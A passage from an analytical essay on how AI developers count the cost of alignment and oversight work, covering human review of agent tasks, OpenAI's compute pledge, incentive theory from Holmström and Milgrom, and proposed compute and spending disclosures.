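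If agents complete 10,000 tasks of 27 hours each, checking all of them would take 27,000 expert hours and cost $4.05m. Checking only the riskiest 2% would take 540 hours and cost $81,000, removing most of the bottleneck.

However, someone or something has to identify that 2%. Suppose 100 of the tasks are dangerous and an automatic filter sends 95 of them to human reviewers. Randomly checking 1% of the remaining tasks would cost another $40,000 but have only about a 5% chance of including any of the five dangerous tasks the filter missed. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find rare faults, though they work well for estimating how often common ones occur.

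A filter that relies on a model's confidence could be especially misleading. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11–30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, depending on the classifier, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels. A developer that sent only uncertain cases to people would therefore have missed more of the mistakes. It is safer to select tasks for human review by what they could affect, such as all work involving dangerous biology, although an agent working for many hours may do things nobody expected when assigning the task.

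OpenAI leaves deployment decisions to people, which is a form of selective review, since there are few such decisions and each can have serious consequences. But the people who make them rely on test results, and models increasingly help produce those results. If the tests are bad, careful review at the end may not reveal the problem. METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations suggests that experts still have to do much of the work that comes before the final review.

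The rule also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If a fault would cost the developer $20,000 and the public $1m, the $405 check is not worthwhile for the developer alone but is easily worthwhile for society.

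## How wrong cost figures could change what AI labs do

One could object that an alignment cost figure that leaves out wages misleads only outsiders and wouldn't change what the developer does, since the developer pays its own bills. The sample project's developer knows that it paid $40m for human work, even if it publishes only the $20m for compute.

But no single person in a large company sees every bill. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström (2016), who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, describes his first job, at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. His task was to collect data for a model that would help top management divide up investment funds. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. Data came in slowly, and connected factories disagreed about it. After some months Holmström advised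 the company to abandon the model, partly because he suspected that factories were gaming it. Headquarters couldn't trust the figures it received, even though each factory may have known its own costs.

An AI developer could have a similar problem. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Developers pay for annotation through vendor invoices and for alignment staff through payroll. A research manager choosing between two training methods may know exactly how many chip-hours each one needs but have only a vague idea of the human hours. How often this happens is unknown, because developers don't publish the figures behind such decisions.

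### Who relies on which figure

A wrong cost figure does harm only if it changes somebody's decision. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagines that a permanent solution to the alignment problem would cost X dollars and that humanity could raise Y dollars in time. If X is far below Y, a higher alignment tax wastes money but doesn't affect whether people find the solution. The same reasoning applies to errors in cost estimates. A manager willing to spend $200m on the sample project's alignment would approve it whether the estimate was $20m or $60m, but a manager with a limit of $50m would approve it only at the lower figure.

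Managers can at least find out the full cost. Investors see company accounts, which mix oversight with other expenses, so they can't tell whether a company has cut its safety work or become more efficient at it. Regulators and the public see only what developers choose or have to disclose, and most current disclosure proposals concern compute.

Developers use each other's cost figures to judge whether they can afford to be as careful. A developer that believes alignment adds 2% to the cost of a rival's model may promise the same level of care, then find that it also needs reviewers it hasn't budgeted for. If it believes the figure is 9%, it may not try to be as careful.

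Researchers who compare safety policies often work with compute alone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. In the model's baseline, moving compute early from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

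These results depend on how much safety knowledge extra compute produces. If the limit is the number of people who can design experiments and judge the results, doubling the compute will achieve less than it does in the model. A regulator that used such a model to set a minimum share of compute for safety research could therefore overestimate the benefit. This doesn't undermine the model's main comparison between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research, because a shortage of people would weaken both options.

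### Why the error can go either way

The narrow view can make the more expensive of two alignment methods look cheaper because it leaves out labor. Adding the other omitted costs can reverse the ranking more than once. Suppose an expert-led method uses $10m of compute and $30m of labor, and an automated method that works equally well uses $25m of compute and $10m of labor. The table adds the omitted costs one at a time.

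| What the developer counts | Expert-led method | Automated method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | $10m | $25m | Expert-led |
| All spending | $40m | $35m | Automated |
| All spending, with reusable work spread over later models | $32m | $35m | Expert-led |
| The same, plus the cost of delay | $38m | $35m | Automated |

A developer that counts only compute chooses the expert-led method and spends $5m more than it needs to. In general, let K be a method's compute cost and O its omitted cost. If the expert-led method needs less compute, leaving out the other costs leads to the wrong choice whenever

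O(expert-led) − O(automated) > K(automated) − K(expert-led).

Here the omitted costs differ by $20m and the compute costs by $15m. If the expert-led method needed only $20m of labor, the omitted costs would differ by $10m, and the method with the lower compute cost would also be cheaper overall.

The row for reusable work assumes that $20m of the experts' labor goes into rubrics that later models can use. With the sample project's 50% depreciation and 10% required return, the first model's share of that $20m is $12m, which lowers the method's cost from $40m to $32m. The automated method produces no reusable work. The last row assumes that the experts take two weeks longer and that each week of delay costs $3m.

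A more complete count is therefore not always a better guide. If this developer added wages but ignored reuse, it would reject a method whose rubrics it might need next year. The table also holds quality constant, but a small difference in how well the methods work could matter more than any of these costs.

The same errors also affect how much a developer spends on alignment in total. Counting the full cost of rubrics when they are written, instead of spreading it over the period they are used, could discourage the developer from starting. Ignoring the time that human review adds could lead it to cut the review short as the release date approaches.

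### Earnings targets and taxes

Evidence that reported figures affect investment comes mainly from other industries. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Asked what they would do if their company was about to miss an earnings target, about 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

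Oversight spending would be an easy target for such cuts. If a company treats rubrics as an immediate expense, canceling $10m of rubric writing raises this year's pre-tax profit by $10m. If it treated them as an asset that lost half its value in the first year, the same cut would raise this year's profit by only $5m, even though later models would lose just as much.

The survey is weaker evidence for AI developers than for ordinary companies, because investors have for years let AI developers run large losses in return for growth. It also records only what executives said they would do, and doesn't compare companies under different accounting rules. Pressure from investors may increase as more AI developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety (*Anthropic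 Files Its S-1*, 2026).

Tax rules could also affect who does the work. Under a law Congress passed in July 2025, US companies can deduct domestic research spending immediately but have to spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years. The law treats software development as research but doesn't mention annotation, so a developer has to work out whether its annotation is part of developing software or an ordinary service.

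The difference would be small for the sample project. If all $6m of annotation took place abroad and counted as research, deducting it would save $1.26m at the 21% corporate tax rate. Spreading the deduction over 15 years would roughly halve its present value at a 10% return, which would cost the developer $0.5–0.6m, or about 1% of the project's $60m. A developer with no taxable profit would save nothing for now, whether or not the deduction was spread out. The wage gap between countries is far larger than this tax difference, so the tax rule alone is unlikely to bring annotation back to the United States.

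### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

A partial figure can do more harm once somebody's pay or reputation depends on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why with an example about teachers. A school can test basic skills but has no good test for curiosity or creative thinking. If it pays teachers for test scores, they may work harder but spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

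In the model, the teacher divides her effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The school pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. She puts more effort into the measured task until a little more would cost her as much as the bonus is worth. If effort on one task makes the other more tiring, she also does less of the unmeasured task. A sensible school allows for this when it sets the bonus. With an accurate test, the best bonus is

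α = B₁ − dB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The term d is the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one.

Suppose an extra hour of effort is worth $100 on the measured task and $150 on the unmeasured one. If d is 0.5, the best bonus is $25. If d is 0.8, the best bonus is −$20, so the school would do better to discourage work on the measured task than to reward it. If the two tasks make each other easier, d is negative. At −0.5, the best bonus rises to $175, more than the measured work is worth by itself. When the test is inaccurate and the teacher dislikes risk, any bonus should be smaller, because a bonus makes her pay depend partly on luck.

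Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied an extreme case in which a worker can move attention freely between tasks and the unmeasured task is essential. Any bonus then draws all of the worker's attention to the measured task, which makes the work worthless. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the measurement is perfect and the worker doesn't mind risk. They suggest that this is why home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder in a hurry might take less care over details, and a contract can't easily measure that care. This conclusion assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. If they did nothing without a bonus, the employer would have to offer one and accept some distortion.

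Some evidence from business fits the model. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of each dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees have a reason to protect their restaurant's future value because they own it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. The model explains this very large difference in pay between nearly identical restaurants, though other explanations are possible.

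Rankings and rubrics are also assets whose future value is hard to measure. A team rewarded only for releasing this quarter's model on time has little reason to write rubrics that will still be useful next year.

The model also applies to safety targets stated in compute. Chip-hours are easier to count than careful human judgment. When a safety budget is fixed, each dollar moved into compute comes out of spending on human work. The next table assumes that a developer needs both and that the value of its safety work is the square root of compute spending multiplied by human spending.

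| Compute | Human work | Total spending | Value of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $20m | $40m | 20.0 |
| $30m | $10m | $40m | 17.3 |
| $36m | $4m | $40m | 12.0 |
| $40m | $10m | $50m | 20.0 |
| $40m | $20m | $60m | 28.3 |

If a developer doubles its safety compute to $40m and halves its budget for human work to help pay for it, it spends $10m more than before and gets no more safety. If it leaves that budget alone, the extra compute makes the work 41% more valuable. A compute target can therefore help or do nothing, depending on where the money comes from. The exact numbers depend on the assumed formula. If compute could easily replace people, shifting money toward it would do less harm.

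### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI set the best-known safety target stated in compute. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

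One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and its capacity then tripled every year, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. The first reading would give the team 80 units, or 2% of the total, and the second would give it 20, or 0.5%. In the final year, the team's share would be about 0.7% under the first reading and 0.2% under the second. OpenAI could therefore meet the literal terms of a promise that sounded like a fifth of its compute by giving the team a small fraction of its compute.

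Old hardware makes the share even harder to interpret. If the team's chips ran at a third of the average speed, 2% of the chips would provide about 0.7% of the computing power.

In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said many teams would contribute. But a broader category is easier to fill with work a developer would have done anyway. Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim without knowing which projects it counted.

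The pledge doesn't demonstrate the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. In their model, a company rewarded for safety compute would provide plenty of it and spend less on people, but according to Kahn, the team had about 25 people and too little compute for its more ambitious ideas. No one seems to have lost pay or faced a penalty for missing the target, so the model's incentive was absent. The evidence also comes only from anonymous sources, one of whom disagreed with the others about when the trouble began.

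The episode does illustrate a weakness of counting money alone. At the sample project's rate of $500,000 a year per researcher, 25 researchers cost $12.5m a year, and a spending figure would include all of it even if they spent much of their time waiting for chips. To tell whether its safety work was adequately supported, a developer would need to look at compute and staffing separately as well as total spending.

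### What developers disclose

Targets stated in compute are still popular. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers give 25% of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs.

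That comparison changes the unit of measurement. A plant's capital costs include the wages of engineers and construction workers as well as equipment, whereas a share of compute includes no wages. If compute makes up 60% of a developer's spending, a quarter of compute is only 15% of total spending. The pledge doesn't cover spending on safety staff, which could be more or less than the additional 10% needed to reach a quarter of the total.

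More detailed proposals aim to slow the development of dangerous capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to log every job that runs on their chips, classify it, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In their example, capability research takes 64% of the compute, customers 21%, monitoring for misuse 4% and other research 4%, while 7% is idle. The developer would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability category, so readers could judge whether they belonged there.

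Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors are needed to check that the compute they can see is doing what the developer reports, and that the developer has no hidden compute. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in a blog version of their proposal that verified figures would let rivals trust a company that said it was slowing down, which might encourage others to follow.

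These disclosures would be a poor measure of what alignment costs, partly because of how they treat work with two purposes. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also makes a model safer. Training on rankings like InstructGPT's would therefore count entirely as capability research. The rule makes sense for a limit on capabilities, since a developer could otherwise avoid the limit by finding some safety benefit in each project. But it means the 4% for other research leaves out much of what most people would call alignment.

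The proposals also leave out human work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that use little compute as negligible. By that standard, the sample project's 60,000 hours of expert work, which cost $9m, would hardly matter. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit compute, but a developer short of compute for capability research could spend more on expert-written programming problems instead. Larsen and Dean recognize human labor as an input that a slowdown could restrict, but the disclosures they propose wouldn't measure it.

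Extending the disclosures to human work would require payroll records, vendors' invoices and a way to classify hours. Such records exist, but hours are harder to classify than compute because people switch between tasks more easily than logged jobs on a chip do. Even for compute, Dean and Larsen hope only to limit the error to about 6% when developers are trying hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4% allotted to other research in their example.

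Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a wider set of measurements, covering how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. Outsiders can learn more of what they want to know from a measure of oversight quality than from a spending figure, because a developer can spend heavily on oversight that misses the important faults.

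State laws currently focus on safety plans and incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and disclose serious safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to say how many people work on safety or how much they spend on it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also mainly requires a published safety framework and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit of whether a developer followed its safety plan might uncover a shortage of reviewers, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a figure for their cost.

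Dean and Larsen would put compute figures in the SB 53 framework at first and later in financial reports, where a false statement would carry more serious penalties. They think this would make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully. Labs could report figures on human work in the same way.

### The case against a fuller count

Counting more of the cost could make developers do less alignment work. The sample project's tax rises from 2% to 6% with wages included, and to as much as 9% with delay. The project is the same, but an executive who wants to cut safety work can cite a larger number. Leike argued that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford large alignment taxes unless everyone has to meet the same standards. If one developer reports 6% and a rival reports 2% because it leaves out wages, investors may conclude that the more open company is wasting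 money.

A larger reported alignment tax might lead labs to cut safety work. That is a good reason to report the parts separately and to have every developer use the same definition, but a weaker reason to leave out wages. A developer that budgets for $20m and then receives bills for $60m will probably make cuts after it has paid for the training runs, when only the review remains. A full count can also reveal savings, such as reusing rubrics instead of rewriting them. It is unknown whether a larger reported tax has ever led to such cuts, since no lab has published a full figure.

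A spending target creates a different problem, because a developer can meet it without doing more alignment work. Holmström warns that strong financial incentives inside companies often backfire, and gives the example of Wells Fargo, where some managers opened phony accounts to increase their bonuses. A developer told to spend 10% on alignment could use less blatant methods. For the sample project, 10% is $100m, or $40m more than the developer spends now. It could describe $40m of ordinary annotation as alignment, and could point to some safety benefit from much of that work. It could also pay its existing reviewers more, or choose the most expensive vendor.

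Westover and Sheffield try to prevent relabeling by classifying doubtful work as capability research, because they would rather miscount some harmless work than let a developer disguise research that speeds up AI. Applied to a spending target, their rule would leave a developer little to gain by relabeling, which a more generous rule would reward. But it would also give no credit for work that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as a doctor's corrections to medical answers. A developer trying to reach the target would then have a reason to replace that work with something that was plainly about safety but possibly less effective.

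Human hours may be worth reporting even if nobody sets a target for them. In earlier research, Holmström showed that an additional measure is valuable only if it reveals something about a person's actions that the existing measures don't, a result called the informativeness principle. Reviewers' hours meet this condition when developers with the same safety compute employ very different numbers of people. They would add little if they always rose in proportion to compute. The total cost in dollars may add less than hours do, because it also changes with wages and vendors' margins.

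Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another way to protect work that is hard to measure. They found that a company should group easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks into another, with weaker ones. For an AI developer, that could mean rewarding engineers for reducing the cost of training runs while paying safety reviewers a fixed salary from a separate budget. The engineers would then have no review hours to cut. Executives might still favor the engineers when dividing money between the two teams, so the separate budget would protect the reviewers only if it was hard to reduce.
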